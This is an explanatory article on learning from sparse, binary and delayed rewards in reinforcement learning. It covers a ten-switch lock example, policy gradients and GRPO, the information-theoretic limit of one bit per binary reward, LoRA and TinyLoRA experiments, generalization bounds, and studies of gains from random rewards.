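# Learning from sparse, binary and delayed rewards in reinforcement learning

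## What sparse, binary and delayed rewards are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Unlike supervised learning, where every training example comes with the correct answer, a reward only indicates how well the program did, not what would have worked better. In many tasks, it gives little information even about how well the program did. A chess program gets one result after a whole game. A language model that writes software may get a single pass or fail for several hundred lines of code, and on a hard task nearly every attempt fails.

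Rewards can be difficult to learn from because they are sparse, binary or delayed. A sparse reward rarely takes a value the learner can learn from. A binary reward has only two possible values. A delayed reward comes long after the actions that caused it. These properties often occur together, and the literature often doesn't distinguish them, but each can occur without the others and needs its own remedies.

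### States, actions and returns

A lock with ten two-way switches illustrates these terms. The learner, or agent, sets the switches one after another, and exactly one of the 1,024 possible combinations opens the lock. After the tenth switch, the agent receives a reward of 1 if all ten are right and 0 otherwise. It gets no earlier feedback on whether any switch is right.

The state is the agent's current situation, here the settings it has chosen so far. An action is one choice, left or right. An episode, which language-model researchers usually call a rollout, is one complete attempt, from the first switch to the reward. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is now usually a neural network. If the policy chooses at random, with probability one half for each side, the agent opens the lock with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 episodes on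 average. Half of all such agents would have their first success by about the 710th episode, but 37% would still have none after 1,024.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the tenth switch is worth 0.39 at the first. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that γ is usually set to 1 when training language models because the goal is to improve the complete answer, so there is no reason to prefer reward that comes early in it.

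The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its present policy. For the random policy on the lock, the value is 1/1,024 at the start and doubles with every right switch, up to 1/2 after nine. After any wrong switch it is 0. The advantage of an action is the difference between the return the agent can expect after taking that action, written Q(s, a), and the value of the state it was in:

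A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Setting the first switch correctly raises the expected return from 1/1,024 to 1/512, so its advantage is 1/1,024. Setting the tenth correctly, after the first nine are right, raises it from 1/2 to 1, so its advantage is 1/2. Both switches are equally necessary to open the lock, but the first choice has an advantage 512 times smaller because the reward still depends on nine more coin tosses.

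### From a reward to a better policy

Suppose that a neural network with parameters θ represents the policy, and let J(θ) be the policy's expected return. To improve the policy, the training program needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the expected return fastest. It cannot compute this gradient by differentiating through the lock, because the lock either opens or stays shut, with nothing in between.

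Policy gradient methods get round this with a piece of calculus. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, and this identity turns the gradient of an average return into an average that the program can estimate by running episodes. The probability of an episode is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probabilities for the actions, and the environment's probabilities for what follows from them. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so they vanish from the gradient, and the agent needs no knowledge of how the lock works. What remains is the REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

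∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The symbol E stands for the average over episodes, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ. The factor ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. It is multiplied by the return minus a baseline b, which sets how far to move in that direction. If this difference is negative, the action becomes less likely. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to zero. But it can greatly reduce the variance of the gradient estimates. A natural baseline is the value of the state, which makes the difference an estimate of the advantage.

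On the lock, with a fixed baseline of 1/1,024, a successful episode makes all ten of its choices more likely, with a weight of almost 1. A failed episode makes all ten of its choices less likely, with a weight of 1/1,024, even though up to nine of them may have been right. Without a baseline, a failed episode changes nothing. The method works because the right settings appear in every successful episode, and the undeserved decreases cancel out over many episodes.

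The same methods train language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is one full answer or, for a model that uses tools, one full run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, called a reward model, gives the answer a graded score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a verifier, which can be a program or a model, instead marks the output as correct or incorrect, for instance by comparing the final number with a known solution or by running the code against tests. In each round of training, the model samples answers to a prompt, the verifier marks each one 1 or 0, the training program turns the marks into advantages, and a policy gradient step makes the tokens of the better answers more likely.

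The advantages need a baseline, and one way to get it is to train another large network as a value function. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which according to Lambert first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, avoids that expense. It samples n answers to the same prompt, with rewards r₁ to rₙ, and scores each against the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

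The mean is the baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on a common scale. Every token of answer i then receives the same advantage Aᵢ. GRPO also limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Its standard form penalises drift from the original model, though many training runs for reasoning now omit this penalty. If all n marks are equal, every numerator is zero and the marks provide no signal for favouring one answer over another.

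### Three definitions and some test cases

A reward is sparse if it takes an informative value in very few of the situations that the agent reaches. A value is informative if it differs from what the agent would have received for almost anything else it does. The uninformative value need not be zero. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, it is −1. A car stands in a valley between two hills, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up to the goal on the right-hand hill, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gather momentum. At each step the agent sees the car's position and velocity, chooses to drive left, drive right or coast, and receives a reward of −1 until it reaches the goal. A run in *PyTorch 1.x Reinforcement Learning Cookbook* (Liu, 2019) shows the usual outcome for an untrained agent. The car rolls back and forth without reaching the top, and every step brings the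 same −1.

Numerically, that reward is as dense as possible, but it carries no information about where the goal is, because the agent gets −1 whatever it does. If the program stops each episode after a fixed number of steps, all failed episodes have exactly the same return. The returns begin to differ only after a first success, since a quicker climb takes fewer steps. Other versions of Mountain Car give a reward of 0 everywhere and 1 at the goal. Before the first success, this reward is no more helpful to the agent than −1 per step.

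Sparsity depends on the policy as well as the task. The lock's reward is sparse for a random policy, but not for one that already sets nine switches correctly and guesses only the last, because that policy opens the lock half the time on average. For language models, the relevant measure of sparsity is the pass rate, which is the probability that the current policy succeeds at a given task in one attempt.

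To judge whether a reward is sparse, it is more useful to count only the moments when a reward is due than to count every moment of an episode. A reward that comes at the end of an episode is then sparse if very few episodes end in anything but the usual result. If every moment counted, any reward that came only at the end of a long episode would be sparse, and "sparse" would mean little more than "delayed".

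A binary reward has two possible values, regardless of how often each occurs. If the return is 0 or 1, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This variance is largest at p = 1/2 and falls to less than 0.001 for the random policy on the lock. Sparsity increases the variation relative to the mean. At p = 1/1,024, the standard deviation of the return is 32 times its mean, so the learner needs a great many episodes to estimate the mean reliably. Binary and sparse rewards are easy to confuse because binary rewards produce returns of 0 or 1 whether or not they are sparse. Lambert, for example, writes that return estimates vary more where rewards are sparse, because more of the samples are 0 or 1 and do not cluster closely.

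A delayed reward comes many actions after the ones that caused it, within the same episode. Andrew Barto describes an easier case, a series of separate trials in which each action is evaluated on its own. Researchers call such tasks bandit problems, after the slot machine. In a Markov decision process, the general model used in reinforcement learning, an action also affects which situations come next. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook gives this as the reason these problems involve delayed reward.

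A reward can be delayed without being binary or sparse, as in chess. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement learning* gives the usual chess reward as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This reward is delayed because a mistake on move 12 may lead to a loss on move 50. It is not binary because it has three values. It is also not sparse against an equal opponent, because results vary from game to game. Against an opponent that always wins, every game gives −1, and the reward is as uninformative as Mountain Car's.

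When a language model answers a question with one word and a verifier marks it right or wrong, the reward is binary and immediate. If the model instead writes a long program and receives 1 when all unit tests pass and 0 otherwise, the reward is still binary but also delayed, because the error may be hundreds of tokens before the end. This reward is sparse if the model's programs rarely pass. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed would make the reward graded, but it would be just as delayed.

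Many implementations treat a language model's entire answer as a single action, which makes the reward immediate but does not remove the difficulty caused by the delay. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so an update that favours the answer favours each token with the same weight, whether or not that token contributed to the result.

Small changes to the lock produce all eight combinations of the three properties, so no property implies another. The entries assume a learner that still chooses at random.

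| Task and reward | Sparse | Binary | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten switches; at the end, 1 if all are right, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ten switches; at the end, 0 for failure, and for success an amount that grows with speed | yes | no | yes |
| One dial with 1,024 positions; 1 for the right position, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | no |
| One dial with 1,024 positions; three of them pay 1, 2 and 5, the rest 0 | yes | no | no |
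| Ten switches; at the end, 1 if at least five are right, otherwise 0 | no | yes | yes |
| Ten switches; at the end, the number of right switches | no | no | yes |
| One switch; 1 if right, otherwise 0 | no | yes | no |
| One dial; the closer to the right position, the higher the reward | no | no | no |

Rewards can also be noisy, which is a separate problem from being sparse, binary or delayed. A reward is noisy if the same behaviour earns different rewards by chance, as when a verifier makes mistakes. The lock's reward is not noisy, because the right combination always opens it. Noise makes sparsity a worse problem. If the verifier misjudged one episode in a hundred, 1,024 random episodes would produce about ten false successes and one real one.

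Feedback is late if it arrives after the learner has begun other episodes. A customer may rate a chatbot's one-word reply a day later, when the chatbot has answered thousands of other people. That rating is late, even though the episode contained no long chain of actions. The lock's reward is delayed but not late, because it comes many actions after the first switch but before the next episode begins.

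### What the lock leaves to solve

Until the lock opens for the first time, every episode returns 0, so a method that learns from the reward alone has no basis for choosing one action over another. Choosing at random takes 1,024 episodes on average to open a lock with ten switches. Each additional switch doubles that number, so a lock with twenty takes more than a million.

All ten choices earned the reward for opening this lock. In most tasks, some actions help, others make no difference and a few do harm, but the reward arrives as one number for the whole episode, so the agent has to work out which actions earned it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. It stresses how hard it is to tell a lucky result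 from one that good decisions produced. The survey sets aside the related problem of structural credit assignment, which concerns the network's individual parameters rather than moments in time.

The problem predates the modern use of the term "reinforcement learning". In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) asked how to distribute credit for winning a game among the vast number of decisions involved. As a warning, he described a program-writing machine that reinforced individual instructions after each success and took about a thousand times longer than pure chance. Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), made the problem a subject in its own right. His *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) introduced a family of methods that learn from the difference between successive predictions, without waiting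 for the final outcome.

A binary reward usually carries little information when success is rare. On the lock, a success rules out 1,023 combinations, while a failure rules out only one. Since a random policy nearly always fails, its average episode provides about a hundredth of a bit, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Minsky quotes Allen Newell, a pioneer of chess programming, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" for a whole game held enough information for any learning in the time available. Newell proposed getting more information from each game by breaking the problem into subgoals and reinforcing each one that the program achieved.

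## How much information a binary reward carries

Information theory measures information in bits. When an outcome happens, it carries −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the learner had assigned to it. *Leveraged Learning* (Chernowitz, 2026) calls this quantity the outcome's surprisal. An outcome with probability 1/1,024 carries ten bits, and a certain outcome carries none.

A right-or-wrong mark has two possible outcomes. At pass rate p, a success carries −log₂ p bits and a failure −log₂(1 − p) bits. The average of the two, with each counted as often as it occurs, is the entropy of the mark:

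H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In supervised learning, the learner sees the correct answer instead of a reward. If only one answer is correct, and the learner would have given it with probability p, that answer carries −log₂ p bits of information.

| Pass rate p | Average bits from a mark | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
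| 0.00001 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

In the last row, the answer carries about 92,000 times as much information as the average mark. A success at that pass rate also carries 16.6 bits, but only about one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. On the ten-switch lock, a success gives the learner all 10 bits of the combination and a failure gives it 0.0014 bits, so an episode of the random policy yields about 0.011 bits on average.

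Seeing the correct answer gives at least as much information on average as seeing the mark, since anyone who has the answer can work out the mark. The two formulas seem to contradict this when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.9, H(p) gives an average of 0.47 bits for the mark, while −log₂ p gives only 0.15 bits for the answer. But −log₂ p is the surprisal only in the case where the learner's favourite answer turns out to be correct, whereas H(p) also includes the cases where it turns out to be wrong. A learner that is 90% sure of an answer should expect at least 0.47 bits from seeing the correct one.

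A reward with only two values can still be informative. If the agent could ask whether each switch belongs on the left, every answer would carry a full bit, and ten answers would give the combination. The lock's reward carries so little information because the result is nearly always no.

### Groups of attempts

GRPO samples K answers to the same prompt, and published accounts disagree about how much information their K binary rewards can carry. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, the rewards have a total entropy of K × H(p), which is at most K bits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) and *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) both use this figure. For groups of eight, pass rates of 4/8, 2/8 and 1/8 give 1.00, 0.81 and 0.54 bits per attempt, or about 8, 6.5 and 4.3 bits per group.

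The number of successes carries much less information. It can take K + 1 values, from 0 to K, so its entropy is at most log₂(K + 1), or 3.2 bits for eight attempts. At a pass rate of one half, its entropy is only 2.5 bits, because four successes are far more common than none or eight. The other 5.5 bits in the list show which attempts succeeded, and a policy gradient method needs that information to determine which answers to reinforce. The count alone, such as three passes out of eight, is only enough to estimate how hard the prompt is.

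The figure log₂(K + 1) also arises when a problem has one correct result and all K sampled answers give different results. Repeated results lower the limit. Suppose that of eight answers to a maths problem, five end in 12 and three end in 15. Given these answers, only three lists of marks are possible: the five pass, the three pass, or none do. The marts therefore carry at most log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, about the correct result. With eight different results, nine lists would be possible and the limit would be 3.2 bits. The marks can carry the full eight bits only if the correctness of each answer is independent of the others, as it might be for eight programs with different bugs.

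K × H(p) can be larger because it measures uncertainty before the learner has looked at the answers, and some of that uncertainty comes from the policy's own random choices. For example, a learner might know that the switch on a one-switch lock belongs on the left and still toss a coin to set it. Each mark would then have an entropy of one bit but give the learner no new information. A policy gradient method usually stores what it has learned only in its policy, so it could use the same marks to move from a coin toss towards the left. For this kind of learner, K × H(p) is a reasonable guide to the strength of the training signal, even though it overstates how much the marks reveal about the task.

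*Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning*, a blog post by Lu (2025) summarising an article by Yingru Li, gives another limit of log₂ B bits for the information in an update with one advantage per episode, where B is the number of episodes in the batch. That is the most a number with B possible values can carry. A right-or-wrong mark has only two possible values, so the one-bit limit is tighter for a single episode.

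### The argument for one bit per episode

If each reward carries at most one bit, N episodes would seem to provide at most N bits. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses this calculation to explain why training a small add-on to a model can work as well as training the whole model. One of its experiments used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on 5.3 million episodes, the limit is 5.3 million bits. Both totals assume that half of all answers pass. At an average pass rate of 10%, the 320,000 rewards would carry at most about 150,000 bits.

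The argument has three premises:

1. The model's own samples contain nothing new about the task until something marks them.
2. A mark carries at most one bit.
3. Processing cannot add information.

To put this formally, let S be what the learner has to find out, such as the combination of the lock. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this the learning target and uses its entropy as the number of bits needed to identify it, which is 10 for the lock. Write I(X; S) for the average number of bits that X provides about S. An episode consists of a sample τ and a mark r, and the information in the two together splits into a sum:

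I(τ, r; S) = I(τ; S) + I(r; S | τ)

The vertical bar means "once τ is known". If the samples contain nothing new about S, I(τ; S) is zero. The other term cannot exceed the entropy of the mark, which is at most 1 bit. The update that the training program computes from τ and r cannot contain more information about S than τ and r do. The policy changes between episodes, but each mark still adds at most one bit, so N episodes provide at most N bits.

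Morris and colleagues take as a premise that, without the reward, a model's continuations contain no useful signal for improving at the task. This is true of the lock, because the agent chose its ten settings by coin tosses unrelated to the combination. It is also true when a language model answers a question in one go, using only its own parameters.

I(τ; S) is no longer zero once something outside the model responds. When a coding agent runs a test and reads an error message that identifies the faulty line, that message becomes part of the sample τ, and it depends on the task. According to Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, research agents run for 5 to 30 minutes per task and produce tool calls, intermediate reasoning and error traces, which training then reduces to a single number. A standard policy gradient uses this information poorly. The agent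 may read the error message and fix the fault within the same episode, but if all the attempts in a GRPO group still fail, the reward produces no policy update, however clear the messages were.

Prompts also give the learner outside information. A collection of 10,000 maths problems, for example, shows the learner what kinds of problem matter before a verifier has marked any answer. The limit of N bits applies to the information the marks add beyond the prompts.

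A reward with two possible values carries at most one bit of information on average, though a single outcome can carry more. A success on the lock, for example, carries ten bits. Verifier mistakes lower the average. The one-bit limit applies however long the episode is. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) considers agents that produce a million tokens before receiving a pass-or-fail mark. That mark still carries at most one bit on average, and reaches one bit only when the success rate is 50%.

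The one-bit limit applies to giving one binary reward per episode, and other forms of reinforcement learning can exceed it. A whole-number reward from 0 to 10 could carry up to 3.5 bits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a 32-bit reward has a theoretical ceiling of 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. If every step is marked right or wrong, an episode of T steps can carry up to T bits. Lu likewise reports that using separate advantages for each step raises the limit to the entropy of the episode's rewards. More rewards help only if the learner cannot predict them, so Mountain Car's constant −1 does not help.

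Information theorists call this premise the data processing inequality. It holds even though a policy gradient update has one entry for each trained parameter, often billions. The training program can compute the direction ∇ log π from the sample alone, before the verifier marks it. With a fixed baseline, the mark only determines which of two numbers multiplies that direction. Training on old episodes again cannot add information either, although it may help a learner that did not use them fully the first time.

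The inequality does not account for computation. The solution to a maths problem follows from the problem, so it would carry no information for a reasoner with unlimited time. A language model has limited time, so the solution can still give it information. Computation alone can therefore improve a policy, as when a chess program that already has the rules searches more moves ahead. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* similarly acknowledges that the bit was invented for the study of communication and that reinforcement learning may need a different notion of information.

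Even when all the premises hold, a limit on the bits a learner receives is not a limit on how much it improves. Chernowitz illustrates this with a hidden rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each of two questions. The learner knows only that the two answers differ. Each answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a learner that predicts them separately starts with two bits of uncertainty, one for each answer. Hearing one answer provides one bit of information but reveals both answers, which removes both bits of uncertainty. Chernowitz calls the ratio of uncertainty removed to information received "leverage", which is 2 in this example.

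Prior knowledge could help far more with the lock. If the agent knew that all ten switches point the same way, only two combinations would remain, and a single one-bit mark would reveal the position of every switch. This does not break the limit, because the correct combination would then have only one bit of entropy. Pretraining may put a language model in a similar position. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the low bit count and argues that a few bits are enough when they concern success at the task and the model is already close to succeeding. By the same reasoning, the essay expects reinforcement learning to fail at teaching a model language from scratch.

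### The lock under three kinds of feedback

How much the feedback matters is easiest to see with a learner that remembers every attempt and its result, and can use all of them to choose the next. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) describes such a learner. The black-box complexity of a problem is the average number of attempts that the best such learner needs on the problem's hardest instance.

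With only a final mark, this learner can only avoid combinations it has already tried. The right one is equally likely to come 1st, 2nd or 1,024th, so the average is 512.5 episodes. This matches the formula 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.5 for n switches, which *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) takes from work by Droste, Jansen and Wegener. Perfect memory therefore only about halves the 1,024 episodes that random guessing takes on average. The learner receives exactly 10 bits by the time the lock opens, usually most of them in the final episode.

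In a toy experiment in *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a post on a personal blog, a small network had to learn one value out of N. When it was shown the value, it needed 2 episodes at every size. When it was told only whether each guess was right, it needed 19, 129 and 599 episodes for N = 10, 100 and 500. All three counts are above N, the average number of random guesses needed to find the value, although the post suggests that the network did slightly better than random search because its episode count grew a little more slowly than N. The counts are also more than twice the average for a learner that keeps a list of its failed guesses, which neural networks don't do. Part of the excess may be the time the network took to settle on the value after finding it.

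Suppose now that after each failure the agent learns which switch was the first wrong one. The switches before it must be right, and the wrong one has only one other setting, so the agent now knows how to set all of them. It keeps these settings and guesses the rest. Each switch has a one-in-two chance of causing one failed episode, so a lock with ten switches takes six episodes to open on average, five of them failures.

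If each switch is marked right or wrong, the first episode provides all ten bits. The agent then flips the switches marked wrong and opens the lock in the second episode, unless it already did so in the first.

| Feedback | Average bits in the first episode | Average episodes to open the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Final mark only | 0.011 | 512.5 |
| Position of the first wrong switch | 2.0 | 6 |
| A mark for every switch | 10 | 2, of which 1 is informative |

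For a lock with twenty switches, the average rises to about 524,000 episodes if the learner receives a final mark, but to only 11 if it receives the position of the first wrong switch. If every switch is marked, one informative episode is still enough.

Being told only how many switches are right is also far better than getting only a final mark. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* reports that, with this feedback, the best possible learner needs on the order of n/log n attempts. The method that achieves this is highly artificial, and most classic evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions by random variation and selection, need on the order of n log n.

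## What the low information rate predicts and what experiments found

If right-or-wrong rewards provide so little information, the change that training makes to a model should take very little space to store, and training should use far more computation per bit of information than supervised learning does. Experiments support the first prediction more strongly than the argument requires. The second is harder to judge because some models improve even when their rewards contain no information.

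### How small an update can be

A trained network depends only on the original network, the prompts, the random numbers used in sampling, and the marks. Someone who had the first three could rebuild the trained network from the marks by rerunning the training program. A list of 320,000 marks takes up 40 kilobytes, so the change made by training has a short description, even though it might alter every weight in the network. Experiments are needed to determine whether training a few weights is enough.

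Thinking Machines ran such experiments with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A a single row. For Llama-3.1-8B, that leaves 3 million trainable parameters. Thinking Machines cite an estimate that a network can store about two bits per parameter, which would give the adapter room for 6 million bits. The 320,000 marks in this experiment could provide at most one bit each. The rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters. With Qwen3-8B and a larger set of harder problems, adapters of several ranks also improved almost exactly as fast as the full network. In supervised learning, by contrast, small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. *Tina*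 applied reinforcement learning with LoRA to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and reports results that match or sometimes beat other reinforcement learning on the same model.

An adapter with nearly 20 times the necessary capacity is a lenient test of the bit count. Morris and colleagues ran a much stricter one using a method they call TinyLoRA. It breaks each weight matrix into components ordered by importance, keeps the top few, and mixes them using fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers that set how much of each random matrix to add, and many layers can share the same numbers. In the best-known run, they trained 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total.

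The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the task was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With 13 trainable parameters, the model reached 91% accuracy through reinforcement learning and 83% through supervised training on worked solutions. With 120, it reached 95% and 84%. Supervised training needed at least a million trainable parameters to perform best.

The size of the improvement from training 13 parameters is less certain, because the paper gives two baselines for the untrained model. The comparison with supervised training uses 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. A results table elsewhere in the paper, which takes its baselines from other researchers, lists 88.2%. From that baseline, the gain is about 3 points, and supervised training of the same number of parameters made the model worse. The same table gives 76.0% as the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Harder tests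 leave more room for improvement. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the 7B model's score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training the full network.

GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, and the model answered each four times in each of three passes, so it received 90,000 marks from the verifier. These could carry up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times the 208 bits that the 13 parameters can hold. The limit of one bit per mark would have allowed a far larger update, so it can't explain why 13 parameters were enough. Before training began, the model must already have been within a 208-bit update of a much better policy. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

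According to Morris and colleagues, supervised training did worse because a worked solution mixes useful steps with incidental wording, and the model has to fit both. In reinforcement learning, updates toward features of an answer that go with success add up over many samples, while updates toward other features cancel out. But the supervised runs also differed in using solutions that the model had not written itself, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on its own answers might behave differently.

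The size of the smallest useful update also depends on the model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones.

### What a small update guarantees

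A small update also limits how much a model can have memorised. A network can't store the answers to 456,000 maths problems in a kilobyte, so if a one-kilobyte update makes it much better at those problems, most of the improvement should carry over to new ones. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this intuition into a guarantee. Without its smaller terms, and for a reward of 0 or 1, their bound is:

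accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √(C ln 2 / 2m)

C is the compressed size of the update in bits, and m is the number of training problems. With 500,000 problems, an update of one kilobyte (8,000 bits) lowers the guarantee by about 7 percentage points. An update 500 times larger would lower it by more than 100 points, leaving no guarantee. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter is too large for a useful guarantee. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, puts the largest usable update at a few kilobytes.

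The experiments met that budget with Qwen3.5-4B in four domains: mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and translating questions into database queries. The accuracy guaranteed with 95% confidence was 9–51% above the original model's and within 6–11% of the trained model's. The guarantee covers only new problems drawn from the same source as the training problems.

To make these tiny updates, the researchers first trained a larger adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained the tiny one to imitate it token by token, a method called on-policy distillation. When they trained the tiny adapter directly on right-or-wrong marks, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average. So about a kilobyte can hold most of what the model learned from reinforcement learning, but an adapter that small is easier to train with a richer signal than one mark per answer.

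### How inefficient the signal is

The best-known estimate of the inefficiency comes from Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which compares bits per token. Ord estimates that a token of pretraining text provides at most 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits later, when the model can predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens, and an agent perhaps a million, before it receives a single reward. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

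Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, so a model may learn less from either kind of training. He adds that a bit of information about success at a task may be more useful than a bit about the wording of a stranger's online comment. To reconcile his estimate with the success of reasoning models, he suggests that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills. If he is right, new models should surprise their developers less often with abilities that nobody trained them for. This is a hypothesis, and the only evidence he gives for it in the essay comes from older game-playing systems.

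A second argument concerns bits per attempt, so it would hold even if every answer were one token long. Averaged evenly over all pass rates from 0 to 1, a mark provides 0.72 bits and the correct answer provides 1.44, only twice as much. But suppose each tenfold increase in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation, so that going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much as going from 1 in 10 to certainty. Training would then spend most of its time at very low pass rates, and each tenfold range of pass rates should count equally in the average. With this weighting, over pass rates from 1 in 100,000 upwards, a mark provides an average of 0.21 bits and the correct answer provides 8.3, about 40 times as much.

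The assumption that each tenfold gain in pass rate takes the same amount of computation comes from scaling laws for pretraining and may not hold for reinforcement learning. The result also depends heavily on the pass rate at the start of training. If pretraining has already raised it to 1 in 10, only the last factor of ten remains, and over that range the averages are 0.76 and 1.7 bits. Developers can also choose tasks that keep the pass rate away from the extremes. The argument explains why reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from, but it is a weak reason not to use reinforcement learning on such a model. These points don't answer Ord's objection about the length of each attempt.

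Defenders of reinforcement learning reply that the few bits it provides all concern success at the task. They also argue that the large volume of information in text acts as noise, because a gradient that improves the prediction of every word only incidentally improves the solution of a maths problem. This would explain how a few hundred updates can transform a model's performance on one kind of task and hardly affect it elsewhere.

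One piece of evidence offered for this reply is that supervised training on a model's own successful answers does worse than a policy gradient, even though it computes a loss on every token. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because supervised training needs the same marks to select the successful answers and so receives no more information about the task. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, a policy gradient step on fresh samples is identical to a supervised step on the successful ones. The two methods can differ only in details such as how often the model generates new answers, how much weight each problem receives and whether failed answers are penalized.

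Experiments also don't consistently favour the policy gradient by a wide margin. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong et al., 2025) found that repeatedly sampling answers and training only on the correct ones was competitive with GRPO, a policy-gradient method. The policy gradient may have a wide advantage over training many times on one fixed collection of the model's successes, but this isn't a general rule.

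### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Fast improvement would be good evidence that the few bits in the reward are valuable if the improvement depended on them. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested whether it does by replacing the verifier. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy before training was 49.4%.

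| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer inside the required box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

For most of these rewards, much of the gain came within the first 50 updates. Rewarding wrong answers still gave the model some information, because they were answers it often reached itself, and matching one required completing a plausible solution. The coin-toss reward carried no information, so its 21.4-point gain must have come from something already in the model, the prompts or the training method.

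Random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction, even though they push each answer up as often as down. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the mechanism open. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 90% can fall no lower than 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore stops some of the downward pushes on likely tokens and none of the upward ones, so over many updates the model does more of what it already tended to do.

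In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python code in its reasoning without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers included code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share with code above 90%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a rise to 100% fewer than 12. The switch to code can explain perhaps half of the 21.4 points, so something else must have improved.

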